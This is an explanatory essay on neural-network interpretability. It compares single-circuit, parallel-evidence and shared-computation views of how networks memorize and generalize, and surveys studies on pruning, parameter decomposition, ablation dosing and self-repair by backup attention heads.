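Vaintrob's figures would be right on average if every circuit always favoured the right answer at odds of about 100 to 1. But such circuits would not be calibrated, because a forecaster who is never wrong should give much higher odds. His argument starts from calibrated forecasters with independent errors, so it can't produce his estimate as an average over all inputs.

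A real network's loss might still fall by the same factor with each new circuit. Training lowers the loss of the combined output, so it doesn't force each circuit to be calibrated by itself. On a task with an exact rule, several circuits could each push moderately towards the right answer on every input. Their log-odds would add, which would produce the constant-factor drop in loss. Several generalizing circuits would then be contributing to one answer, which is the sense of parallel evidence that matters here, but the drop would not come from combining independent forecasts.

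The estimate therefore suits tasks where the circuits never conflict. If the circuits' errors are independent, the slower rate is more likely on natural photographs, where ears are sometimes hidden and some beagles look like Labradors.

### When circuits share evidence

Two circuits that process the same photograph are unlikely to make independent errors. If the photograph is blurred, both the ear and the snout will be hard to recognize. Suppose two circuits are each wrong on 1% of inputs, and half of each circuit's errors are shared with the other. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 0.985 to 0.005, or 197 to 1, but a network that adds their log-odds as if their errors were independent will give odds of 9,801 to 1.

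The extreme case is three circuits that all respond to the same ear in the same way. They are right or wrong together, so the true odds are still 99 to 1, but adding their evidence gives odds of nearly a million to one. Accuracy stays at 99%, but the loss is 13.8 on the 1% of inputs where the circuits are wrong, which makes the average loss about 0.14. That is two and a half times the loss with one circuit and about 80 times the loss with three independent ones.

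Researchers know this problem well from naive Bayes, a simple classifier long used to sort documents. It treats each word as independent evidence about the topic and adds up the log-odds. But some words tend to appear together. An article that contains "prime" is more likely to contain "minister", so the second word adds less evidence than it would alone. Bennett, in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes’ Posterior Estimates*, presents evidence that the classifier's probabilities approach zero or one exponentially as documents get longer, because new words don't always add new information. *Improved Naive Bayes for Extremely Skewed Misclassification Costs* notes that the independence assumption is rarely valid but does surprisingly little harm to accuracy. It does more harm to the classifier's confidence, which the loss depends on.

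Good gives a rule that works with or without independence:

weight of A and B together = weight of A + weight of B given A.

The second term is only the evidence B adds once A is known. If B repeats A, that term is zero, so repeated evidence has no effect. To follow this rule, a network would have to reduce the contribution of a circuit that overlaps with another.

Training can do this by adjusting the weights between the circuits and the output. With three copies of one circuit, cutting each contribution to a third brings the total back to 99 to 1. Hinton's method needs an equivalent step when experts are trained separately, which is to raise their probabilities to a fractional power before multiplying them. This shrinks their log-probabilities. If the fractions add to one, several identical experts give the same prediction as one of them. Independent circuits, by contrast, should each keep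 their full weight.

But training can find the right weights for the circuits only if they fail on some training examples. Once a network gets every training example right, overconfidence doesn't increase its loss on those examples, so a very small training loss can't distinguish three independent circuits from one piece of evidence that the network counts three times. The difference would appear in held-out data, on inputs where the evidence is misleading.

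### When a circuit is too sure of itself

Calibration matters because each circuit's influence depends on its confidence. Suppose two circuits favour "Labrador" at 100 to 1 each and a third favours "beagle" at a million to one. Their summed evidence favours "beagle" at 100 to 1. If the third circuit is that reliable, the network should answer "beagle". If it is badly calibrated, its excess confidence may outweigh the evidence from two better circuits.

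*Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion* (2014) describes the same weakness in products of experts that predict a number. Each expert supplies an estimate and a variance expressing its uncertainty, and the combined estimate gives more weight to experts with a low variance. One expert with a biased estimate and too low a variance can therefore make the combined estimate inaccurate. A single expert can effectively rule out an answer in a product by giving it a very low probability, whereas in an average the other experts would limit its effect.

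Good similarly advises against adding up the weights that different jurors give to the evidence, because one juror may overestimate a piece of evidence that another underestimates. A network has an advantage over a jury because training can correct a circuit that is always too confident by the same factor. The same correction doesn't work for a circuit that is too confident on some inputs and too cautious on others.

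Hinton's later paper also suggests that experts should be trained together rather than separately. In his simulations, experts that had specialized by themselves were far more likely to get stuck in a poor solution than experts that started vague and trained together. Circuits in an ordinary network train together, which should make their sum better calibrated but makes it less likely that any one of them predicts well by itself.

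### Evidence that doesn't add

Addition is the right way to combine independent pieces of evidence about the same question, but networks also need to combine answers to different questions. In *Logical Activation Functions*, Lowe, Earle and colleagues treat the values inside a network as log-odds that features are present, and derive operations on those values that match AND, OR and XNOR (whether two features are both present or both absent).

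Combining features with AND or OR gives different results from adding their log-odds. Suppose one feature is probably present, with log-odds of 2, and another is probably absent, with log-odds of −2. Their sum is zero. If the features are independent, the log-odds that both are present is about −2.1, and the log-odds that at least one is present is about 2.1. A network that has to recognize a floppy ear on a yellow dog needs something like AND before it has any evidence to add.

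In some tasks, a single feature gives no evidence about the answer. In Merrill and colleagues' parity task, three of the input values determine the answer, but if the values are random, knowing only one or two of the three leaves both answers equally likely. Three circuits that each read one value would therefore give no evidence even when their outputs are added together. The network needs a circuit that reads all three values, and it could have just one such circuit or several in parallel.

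Finding that a network adds numbers at its output is weak evidence for the parallel-evidence view, because the numbers may be steps in a single computation, like the terms in Oskin's sum. The view requires at least two of the numbers to each favour the right answer on unseen inputs without the others. They must also be wrong on different inputs for the sum to be much more accurate than the best of them.

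## The view that memorizing and generalizing share one computation

On the shared-computation view, a researcher could not remove a network's memorized answers and its general rule independently. On the other two views, the network divides into circuits, so a researcher could in principle remove either one and leave the other intact. In the strong form of the shared-computation view, memorization and the rule have no separate parts. In a weaker form, they have some separate parts, but the network computes its memorized answers from the rule's results, so damaging the rule also damages the memorized answers.

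Memorization and a general rule give the same answer on a correctly labeled training example. To tell them apart, researchers give some examples wrong labels, which the network can fit only by memorizing them.

### Memorizing a wrong sum

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on two tasks. The first was adding two four-digit numbers, with 40,000 training sums. In the main runs, 5% of the sums had a wrong answer in which every digit differed from the true one, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. The second task was answering questions about invented people, such as "Who is the boss of the boss of Adam?" The training text contains the facts that Adam's boss is Dana and that Dana's boss is Felix, so the network has to find Dana, the "bridge", to get to Felix. In this task, 320 of the 6,400 training questions had a wrong answer.

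By the end of training, the networks reproduced the wrong labels and answered unseen questions almost perfectly. The addition network learned the rule first. By step 4,000, it gave the true sum for almost all the wrongly labelled examples, although it had never seen those sums. It started giving the wrong labels only after step 5,000. This is the reverse of grokking, where memorization comes first.

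Du and colleagues examined what the trained network computed on wrongly labelled sums by applying its final output step to the values in earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. They looked at the first digit of the answer, because a network given the correct first digit produced the other correct digits almost perfectly. After the third of four layers, the top-scoring digit was the true one for about 50% of these sums and the memorized one for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. A model with half a billion parameters, trained from scratch on the same task, went through the same two stages.

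The network therefore still computes the rule when it gives a memorized answer. This doesn't show that memorizing and generalizing share a computation, because the result would be the same if a separate memorizing circuit gave the wrong digit a large enough logit in the last layer. Distinguishing the two explanations requires damaging the components that compute the rule and measuring whether the network gives fewer memorized answers.

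### Damaging the rule

The bridge person, Dana, makes this possible. A network that had simply stored Howard as the answer to "Adam, boss, boss" would not need her. Du and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the bridge person from a layer's values, and then deleted the directions that the probes relied on. The probability of the memorized answers fell substantially, especially when the deletion was in layer 2, but the probability of correct answers to unseen questions fell more. Recalling memorized answers therefore uses the bridge person, but relies on it less than answering unseen questions does.

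Disabling attention heads gave a similar result. In the question-answering network, Du and colleagues disabled the heads that carry the person and the two relations, which hurt answers to unseen questions badly and memorized answers more mildly. In the addition network, disabling the heads that read the leading digits had the same uneven effect. Disabling the heads that read the second digits hurt memorized answers about as much, but hurt answers to unseen sums only mildly. The rule uses the second digits only to work out whether to carry a one, whereas memorization apparently uses them to identify the particular sum, so the two rely on the same parts to different extents.

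Du and colleagues also extracted one circuit for generalizing and one for memorizing, each a set of connections between components that recovers most of the difference in logits. In the question-answering network, when circuits had to recover 99% of that difference, the circuit for unseen questions contained 19% of all connections and the circuit for memorized answers contained 37%. The published percentages imply that about 95% of the first circuit also belonged to the second, compared with 37% expected by chance. When circuits had to recover only 90%, the share was 63%, compared with 6% expected by chance. The overlap exceeds chance at both thresholds, but the claim that the memorizing circuit contains the generalizing circuit depends on the threshold. Some of the shared connections may also serve to read names and relations, which any answer to such a question would require. Li and Subramani's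 finding that a task's common core was hardly specific to that task is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

Single neurons show how the addition network stores its exceptions. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The network had memorized 3536 + 4028 as 6108, though the true sum is 7564. During memorization, the neuron's activation on this example fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its response to other sums kept its general shape. Du and colleagues then replaced the trained network's neuron activations with those from the checkpoint before memorization, one layer at a time. In the higher layers, this sharply reduced memorization but had only a slight effect on performance on unseen sums.

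The researchers could remove memory and keep the rule, but damaging the rule's intermediate results also damaged memory, so the dependence is mostly one-way. This supports the weaker form of the view and counts against the strong one. It also fits the theory of circuit efficiency, in which a network needs extra weights only for examples it would otherwise get wrong. None of these experiments shows whether the rule is one circuit or several.

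### A network that pruning can divide

An earlier experiment found that memorization and the general rule could be separated in both directions. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on addition modulo 97. They used half of the 9,409 possible questions for training and assigned random answers to 35% of them. Without weight decay or other regularization, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training data, including the random answers, and on the held-out data.

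On this task, the neurons that carry out the rule have weights that rise and fall in a regular wave as the input number goes from 0 to 96. Doshi and colleagues measured this by splitting a neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies, with sizes c₁, c₂ and so on, and calculating the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = (sum of the fourth powers of the c's) / (sum of the squares of the c's)².

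The ratio is 1 if all the weight is in one wave and about 0.01 if the weight is spread evenly over all of them. In the trained network, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low.

The researchers then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest ratios, accuracy on the wrongly labelled examples fell, while accuracy on held-out questions and correctly labelled training questions stayed high. When they started with the highest ratios, the network lost the rule but kept its memorized wrong answers. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training questions fell along with held-out accuracy, so the memorizing neurons did not store a full second copy of the correct answers.

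This is a much cleaner division than Du and colleagues found, perhaps because of the network's design. With a single hidden layer, no hidden neuron receives another's output, so a memorizing neuron could not reuse the rule's result. Du and colleagues' networks had four or eight layers, which made reuse possible. The loss function may matter too. Doshi and colleagues trained with squared error, which penalizes an output for overshooting its target as well as for falling short. Once the rule gives the right output, memorizing the same answer can only increase the loss. Under cross-entropy, extra evidence for the right answer always lowers the loss a little, so memorization and the rule are more likely to overlap on correctly labelled examples.

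Even here, the rule didn't divide neatly into neurons. Doshi and colleagues stress that all the generalizing neurons perform the computation together.

### A spectrum in larger models

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar division in OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion parameters. Wave patterns don't help with ordinary text, so the researchers ranked directions in the weights by curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

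For a single memorized passage, the loss is very sensitive to changes in the weights along certain directions. These directions differ between passages, so the loss averaged over many texts is nearly flat along each of them. The average stays curved along directions that many texts rely on. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected memorization to be in the flat directions.

Calculating the curvature exactly is impractical for a model of this size, so they used an approximation. For each weight matrix, they recorded the values going in and the gradients coming back (how the loss responds to changes in the matrix's output) over about 20 million tokens, or word fragments. They found the main directions of each. Pairing input direction *j* with output direction *i* gives one component of the matrix, with

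curvature ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ,

where μⱼ is the average squared size of the inputs along their direction and λᵢ is the average squared size of the gradients along theirs. A component therefore ranks high if its input is often large and its output often affects the loss.

In three of the model's 32 layers, they kept the highest-ranked components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. The table shows the remaining accuracy on several kinds of task.

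| Task | Accuracy after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edit also did some general damage. Perplexity (*e* raised to the average loss) rose from 19.04 to 22.84 on ordinary text, which means the loss rose by about 0.18.

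Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the chief executives of companies but changed little on the largest cities of countries. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

The gradual decline from logic to recitation suggests that a large model has no sharp boundary between memory and rules. The underlying measurements also show only a difference in degree, since at one layer memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions just 23% more strongly than ordinary text did. But the edit removed nearly all the recitation and left logical reasoning almost unchanged, which would be surprising if the two shared all their computation.

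The arithmetic result is harder to interpret because the model may have memorized sums, or it may have learned a precise general method that it needs for few texts. Both would have low average curvature, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can only speculate about which it is. They rank components by how widely the model uses them, which is not quite the same as ranking them by whether they generalize.

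They also tested an image classifier with 86 million parameters, trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Before the edit, the network gave 81.6% of those images their memorized label and 10.5% their true label. After the edit, it gave 3.5% their memorized label and 66.5% their true label, and its accuracy on unseen images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. So for most of the randomly labeled images, the network could still produce the general answer once it stopped giving the memorized one. This agrees with what Du and colleagues saw in their addition network.

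### Many weights, one function

A more theoretical objection is that there may be more than one way to divide a network into circuits. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that many different settings of the weights produce the same function, a property called degeneracy. In an attention head, for example, two weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so doubling every number in one and halving every number in the other leaves the output the same. Weights can also change without changing the function when the activations of neurons are linearly dependent, meaning that some are weighted sums of others.

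Suppose two neurons in the dog classifier always have the same activation, and both feed the "Labrador" logit. Only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the logit. If that sum is 4, the weights could be 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 6 and −2, and all three networks would give the same answers with the same loss. But setting the first neuron to zero removes the pair's whole contribution in the first network, removes half of it in the second, and turns it into evidence against "Labrador" in the third. So we can't tell from the network's behaviour how many neurons are contributing.

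Bushnaq and colleagues think degeneracy hides a network's structure, and they argue that networks made of separate modules are likely to be more degenerate. They don't conclude that networks have no real parts, which would take a further argument. A trained network has definite weights, so ablating one of its neurons has a definite result. But we can write those weights as a sum of parts in endlessly many ways. Unless there is some principle for choosing one of these sums, the number of circuits depends on how we describe the network.

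### Searching for parts by a stated criterion

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to provide that principle. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for components that add up to the network's weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input, then trains those components to reproduce the network's output without the others.

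They tested the method on toy networks that they already knew a sensible way to divide. One network compresses 40 input features into 10 internal dimensions, using a matrix of 400 weights. The method found a component for each feature. These components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 is perfect), but were about 6% too small. Another network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons and has about 100,000 weights. The method found a component for each function, although some components also partly computed a second function. When the researchers split the 50 neurons between two layers, the method still worked, but with more imperfections.

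This method takes a lot of computation, because every component is as large as the whole network, and it works only with carefully chosen settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduces the computation by splitting each weight matrix into very simple pieces. For each input, a small predictor estimates which pieces are unnecessary. The new method then shrinks those pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. It recovered the known parts in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones. The researchers still had to group the pieces into full components, which was easy only because they already knew the right groups.

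In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) applied the method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about a hundredth of the size of the model that Merullo and colleagues edited. Besides random ablations, they used adversarial ones, which search for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal does the most damage. This test is stricter because two pieces might cancel when both are present but do harm when only one is. They report that many of the pieces are easy to interpret, that some carry out computations spread over several attention heads, and that they could edit the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons. But nobody knows the right way to divide a language model, so they can't check the pieces against a known answer as they could with the toy networks.

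These results show that a criterion can pick out sensible parts, at least in small networks. They are weaker evidence that every network has such parts, because the method assumes that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey acknowledge this, and they aren't confident that their measure of simplicity is the best one. A different measure might divide the same network differently.

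The preference for few components could also hide parallel evidence. Suppose two circuits each add 4.6 to the log-odds of "Labrador". Removing one lowers the probability of "Labrador" from 0.9999 to 0.99. The 2026 method compares outputs by their KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which here is only about 0.009. Because that difference is so small, a search for the fewest necessary parts might remove one of the circuits as unnecessary, even though removing it makes the loss on that photograph a hundred times larger.

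### What would count against the view

Doshi and colleagues' pruning experiment rules out the strong form of the view for one shallow network. For deeper networks, the most useful result would be to remove the rule while keeping the memorized answers, the half of the experiment that has not yet succeeded in Du and colleagues' networks. If removing some of a network's components ruined its answers to unseen questions but hurt the memorized ones no more than removing a random set of the same size, even the weaker form would be false for that network.

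Parameter decomposition offers another test. Researchers could train a deep network on partly wrong labels and decompose it several times, varying the random seed and the measure of simplicity. The results would count against the view if the runs kept finding the same parts, and if the network could handle the memorized examples without the rule's parts, using parts it never needed for unseen inputs. If each run divided the network differently, the circuits would look more like products of the method than parts of the network.

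## What removing a circuit does to the loss under each view

If a network divides into parts that a researcher can remove one at a time, the views predict different changes in the loss. The calculations here are for two classes and start from a network with a margin of 13.8 on every input, which gives a loss of 0.000001. They assume that removing a circuit takes away only its contribution to the margin. An input with no margin left is a tie between the two classes, with a loss of 0.693.

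### Four patterns of damage

On the single-circuit view, each circuit covers its own inputs. Suppose a general circuit supplies the whole margin on 90% of inputs, and memorizing circuits supply it on the other 10%. Removing the general circuit turns 90% of inputs into ties and gives an average loss of 0.9 × 0.693 = 0.624. Removing only the memorizing circuits gives 0.069. Removing both makes every input a tie and gives a loss of 0.693, which is the sum of the other two losses because the circuits cover separate inputs.

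On the parallel-evidence view, three circuits might each supply a margin of 4.6 on every input. Removing one leaves a margin of 9.2 and a loss of 0.0001. Removing another raises the loss to 0.01, and removing the last raises it to 0.693. The first two removals each multiply the loss by about 100. The last multiplies it by only 69, because the loss stops growing exponentially as the margin approaches zero.

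A network could also have a backup circuit, which contributes only when the main circuit is missing. Removing either circuit alone doesn't change the loss, but removing both raises it to 0.693. The intact network fits the single-circuit view because only the main circuit produces the answer, even though the backup could also produce it.

Finally, the parts might be steps in a chain, such as one that finds the ear and another that identifies the breed from it. Removing either step makes the network lose the correct answer, and removing both does no further damage. The whole chain is one circuit by the definition used here.

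In the table, A and B are the two parts the researcher removes. L₀ is the intact network's loss, L₁ the loss without A, L₂ the loss without B, and L₁₂ the loss without both. In the row for parallel evidence, a third circuit stays in place.

| Pattern | L₁ | L₂ | L₁₂ | L₁₂ − L₁ − L₂ + L₀ | Same expression with ln L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coverage | 0.624 | 0.069 | 0.693 | 0 | −11.0 |
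| Parallel evidence | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0 |
| Backup | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 13.4 |
| Steps in a chain | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.693 | −13.4 |

The last two columns give a double-ablation test. If the expression is zero when computed on the loss, the damage from the two ablations adds, as with separate coverage. If it is zero when computed on the logarithm of the loss, the damage multiplies, as with parallel evidence. Backup makes both expressions positive, and a chain makes both negative. A researcher who calculated only the first expression could mistake parallel evidence for a weak backup, because its value under parallel evidence, 0.0098, is far larger than the original loss.

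The weaker form of the shared-computation view predicts that memorized inputs behave like a chain and the rest behave as they would under separate coverage. Removing the rule ruins every input, including the memorized ones that depend on it, and gives a loss of 0.693. Removing the memorizing parts ruins only the 10% of inputs that are memorized and gives a loss of 0.069. Removing both gives 0.693, so the first expression comes to −0.069.

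Researchers don't use the word "redundancy" consistently for these patterns. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses it for medical language models in which removing two kinds of component together has less effect than the sum of removing each separately. The one clear case was AlphaMed-8B, where the joint effect was 24% below the sum. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses the word the same way for pairs of features in a model of cell biology, where the median ratio of the joint effect to the sum was 0.74. But when one component backs up another, removing both does more damage than the sum of removing each. Less damage than the sum suggests that the components are steps in a chain, or that the effect can't grow any further.

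### Why single inputs tell more than averages

A few hard inputs can make the test misleading because they dominate the average loss. In the earlier example of 9,999 inputs with a margin of 13.8 and one tie, suppose that three parallel circuits supply each of those margins and the tie never changes. The average loss then rises from 0.00007 to 0.00017 without one circuit and to 0.0101 without two. The logarithmic expression comes to 3.2 when it should be zero, which falsely indicates backup.

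Measuring the margin separately on each input avoids this. The next table shows how much margin one input loses. For separate coverage, the input is one that circuit A handles.

| Pattern | Margin lost without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coverage | 13.8 | 0 | 13.8 |
| Parallel evidence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 13.8 |
| Steps in a chain | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.8 |

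Separate coverage and parallel evidence are both additive on this scale, so to distinguish them the researcher has to check whether the two ablations affect the same inputs. Under parallel evidence, the same input loses margin in both ablations, while under separate coverage each input loses margin in only one.

The average margin can't distinguish separate coverage from parallel evidence. If one circuit handles 90% of inputs and the other handles the remaining 10%, ablating them reduces the average margin by 12.4 and 1.4, respectively. The reductions are the same if both circuits contribute on every input, with one adding 12.4 to the margin and the other adding 1.4.

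The margin is also more reliable than the loss when circuits disagree, because the effects of removing each circuit still add up in the margin but no longer do in the loss. The calculation for separate coverage assumed that the general circuit contributes nothing to memorized inputs. But with an irregular French verb, the general rule may favour the wrong, regular form. Suppose the rule contributes −13.8 to the margin and the memorized exception contributes 27.6. Removing the memorized exceptions then gives those verbs a margin of −13.8 and a loss of 13.8 each, far worse than a tie. If they make up 10% of inputs, the average loss is 1.38, but removing the rule as well lowers it to 0.693.

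### How to read "accuracy"

Vaintrob says that removing a circuit degrades accuracy additively on the single-circuit view and multiplicatively with parallel circuits. This isn't literally true of the three circuits above, because accuracy stays at 100% until the last one is removed. His claim makes sense if "accuracy" means the error rate or the loss, which his post treats as roughly proportional to each other.

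Even then, the removals multiply the loss by unequal factors if the circuits sometimes make mistakes. With the three independent circuits that are each right 99% of the time, removing the first raises the error rate from 0.03% to 1%, removing the second leaves it at 1%, and removing the third raises it to 50%. The average loss rises more steadily, by factors of about 9, 4 and 12.

### What goes in the removed part's place

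These predictions assume that an ablated circuit contributes exactly zero, which real ablations don't guarantee. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the common methods on a single scale. They gave language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in only one detail, and recorded a neuron's value on each. A dose of +1 means that the neuron has its normal value, −1 means that it has its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither answer. If the researcher sets the neuron to a value *v*, then

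dose = 2 × (midpoint − v) / (value on the opposite statement − normal value).

For example, suppose a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of 2 × 2 / (1 − 3) = −2, so the neuron now gives twice as much evidence for "false" as it normally does on the false statement. On the false statement, the dose is +2, which doubles the neuron's evidence for "false", the right answer.

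Suppose three parallel circuits each contribute 4.6 to the margin, for a total of 13.8. Zeroing one of them could multiply its contribution by −2, changing it to −9.2 instead of 0. The total margin would then fall to zero, and the circuit would look like an essential step in a chain.

Resampling causes a different error. With two equally common classes, half of the replacements come from an input of the same class and leave the evidence roughly as it was, while the other half reverse it. Resampling one of the three parallel circuits would leave a margin of 13.8 half the time and 4.6 the other half. The average loss would be about 0.005, fifty times the predicted 0.0001. Mean ablation gives a dose close to zero on average, but under Ahmad and colleagues' formula the dose can be large for a pair of statements on which the neuron's values barely differ.

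### Normalization can hide the damage

Language models rescale their internal activity just before computing the logits. The usual operation, LayerNorm, divides by a number S that is proportional to the overall size of the activity. If an ablation shrinks the activity, S falls to a smaller value, S′, and whatever remains gets amplified. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the effect, which amounts to

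new logit = (S / S′) × (old logit + change in the ablated part's direct contribution).

The same formula applies to the margin. Suppose a researcher removes one of the three parallel circuits and S / S′ is 1.1. The margin is then 10.1 instead of 9.2, and the loss is 0.00004 instead of 0.0001. In an extreme case, the activity might consist only of the three equal contributions, all in the same direction. Removing one would make S / S′ equal to 1.5, and removing two would make it 3. The margin would return to 13.8 in both cases, so it could not distinguish parallel evidence from backup.

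Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one attention head in Pythia-160M. They picked a head that shows the effect well and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of those tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across many layers of several models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they describe this as a rough guide.

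Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation in their experiments to rescaling. They set neurons to the values they take on the opposite statement, which does not necessarily shrink the activity as deletion does. How much rescaling contributes therefore depends on the ablation method.

### Later components that compensate

In GPT-2 small, other components can also make up for those that are removed. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this to 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. When they removed all three, by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names, the margin of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. Eight other heads,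 which the researchers called backup name movers, compensated for the removal.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network and could make it less dependent on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. When they removed a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The pattern was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a straight-line fit between the layer's contribution and the amount of compensation explained 92% of the variance.

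Compensation on this scale would lead a researcher to count far too many circuits. If the network restored 70% of the margin lost by removing one of three parallel circuits, the margin would fall by 1.4 instead of 4.6, and the loss would rise by a factor of four instead of a hundred. A researcher who ignored the compensation would divide the full margin of 13.8 by 1.4 and conclude that it came from ten weak circuits.

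Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models on ordinary text and compared each head's direct contribution to the logit with the actual change in the logit. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they call the other 0.3 self-repair. Self-repair was usually partial, and for the same head it varied widely from one token to another, so no fixed correction would account for it. Sometimes the model's prediction even improved after they removed a head that had supported the right answer.

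### Testing the backup heads

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing the three name-mover heads lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined. That ratio would be 1 if the groups supplied evidence in parallel, whereas with pure backups, removing either group alone would do no damage. These heads fall between the two cases, because the backups already contributed a little before the name movers were removed and contributed more afterward.

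Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backup heads at their original outputs. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the change in the backups causes some of the recovery. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method no longer picked out the same backups.

However, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports that, on the same task, the four backup heads most like name movers each had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, with an interaction of at most 0.02. By the margin test, those four supply parallel evidence, and "backup" is a misleading name for them. The two studies' results may be compatible if the other four backup heads account for most of the growth that Gong and colleagues measured.

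The same study found a chain of heads earlier in the circuit. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and S-inhibition heads use their output to steer the name movers away from "John". For all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head before it in the chain, removing both did less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

Even if several name movers add evidence at the output, they depend on some of the same earlier steps, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that also repeated "Mary", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. Several heads that copy one upstream result don't give the independent evidence that the odds rule needs. Removing the shared step would give the result expected of a chain, even though removing the name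 movers would give the result expected of parallel evidence or backup.

Single ablations can miss such heads. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined ten heads from this circuit in pairs and found that removing any one of three of them alone had almost no effect. Two of those three were among Wang and colleagues' three name movers.

A circuit can also reproduce a network's answers while leaving out another circuit that does the same job. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit had 87% of the whole model's margin. To check whether it left anything out, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared the margins. When they searched for the heads whose removal would make the two margins differ most, they found sets that produced a difference of 3.09, compared with the whole model's original margin of 3.56. The model therefore contained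 much more that could affect the answer than those 26 heads.

### Backup or released opposition

Some compensation happens without a spare circuit. Rushing and Nanda describe a case where one component adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later component, responding to it, subtracts 0.7. Removing the earlier component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. This looks like 0.7 of self-repair, although no other component has started to support the answer. McGrath and colleagues found both this effect and increased support for the answer from later attention layers.

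Opposition of this kind is common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote in five of seven language model families. The strength of the correction depends on the strength of the previous layer's output. They did not find this correction in GPT-2, so it can't explain the name-mover results.

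Ahmad and colleagues argue that released opposition explains self-repair in general. They tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters, in which one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They varied the dose to those neurons and measured 81 later units. The contributions of 68 units to the verdict changed linearly with the dose, and 52 of those units helped the right answer more as the main signal weakened. The linear fits also predicted the contributions at doses left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

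A straight line is evidence against a backup that switches on only after the main circuit fails. It doesn't rule out a backup that grows gradually, because Ahmad and colleagues define a "counterweight" only by its slope. A head that already supports the right answer and supports it more as the main signal weakens would also count as a counterweight. They also studied just one true-or-false task and chose units whose outputs were obviously connected with truth or falsity.

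*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates increased contributions from released suppression in GPT-2 XL. With ten heads removed, the model recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from increased contributions by components outside a known group of suppressing heads. With twenty or more removed, this increase was at least twice as large as the release of suppression. The increase may still include some released opposition from components outside that group. The paper also found compensation when heads were damaged by crudely rounding their weights, so compensation isn't only a side effect of removing heads.

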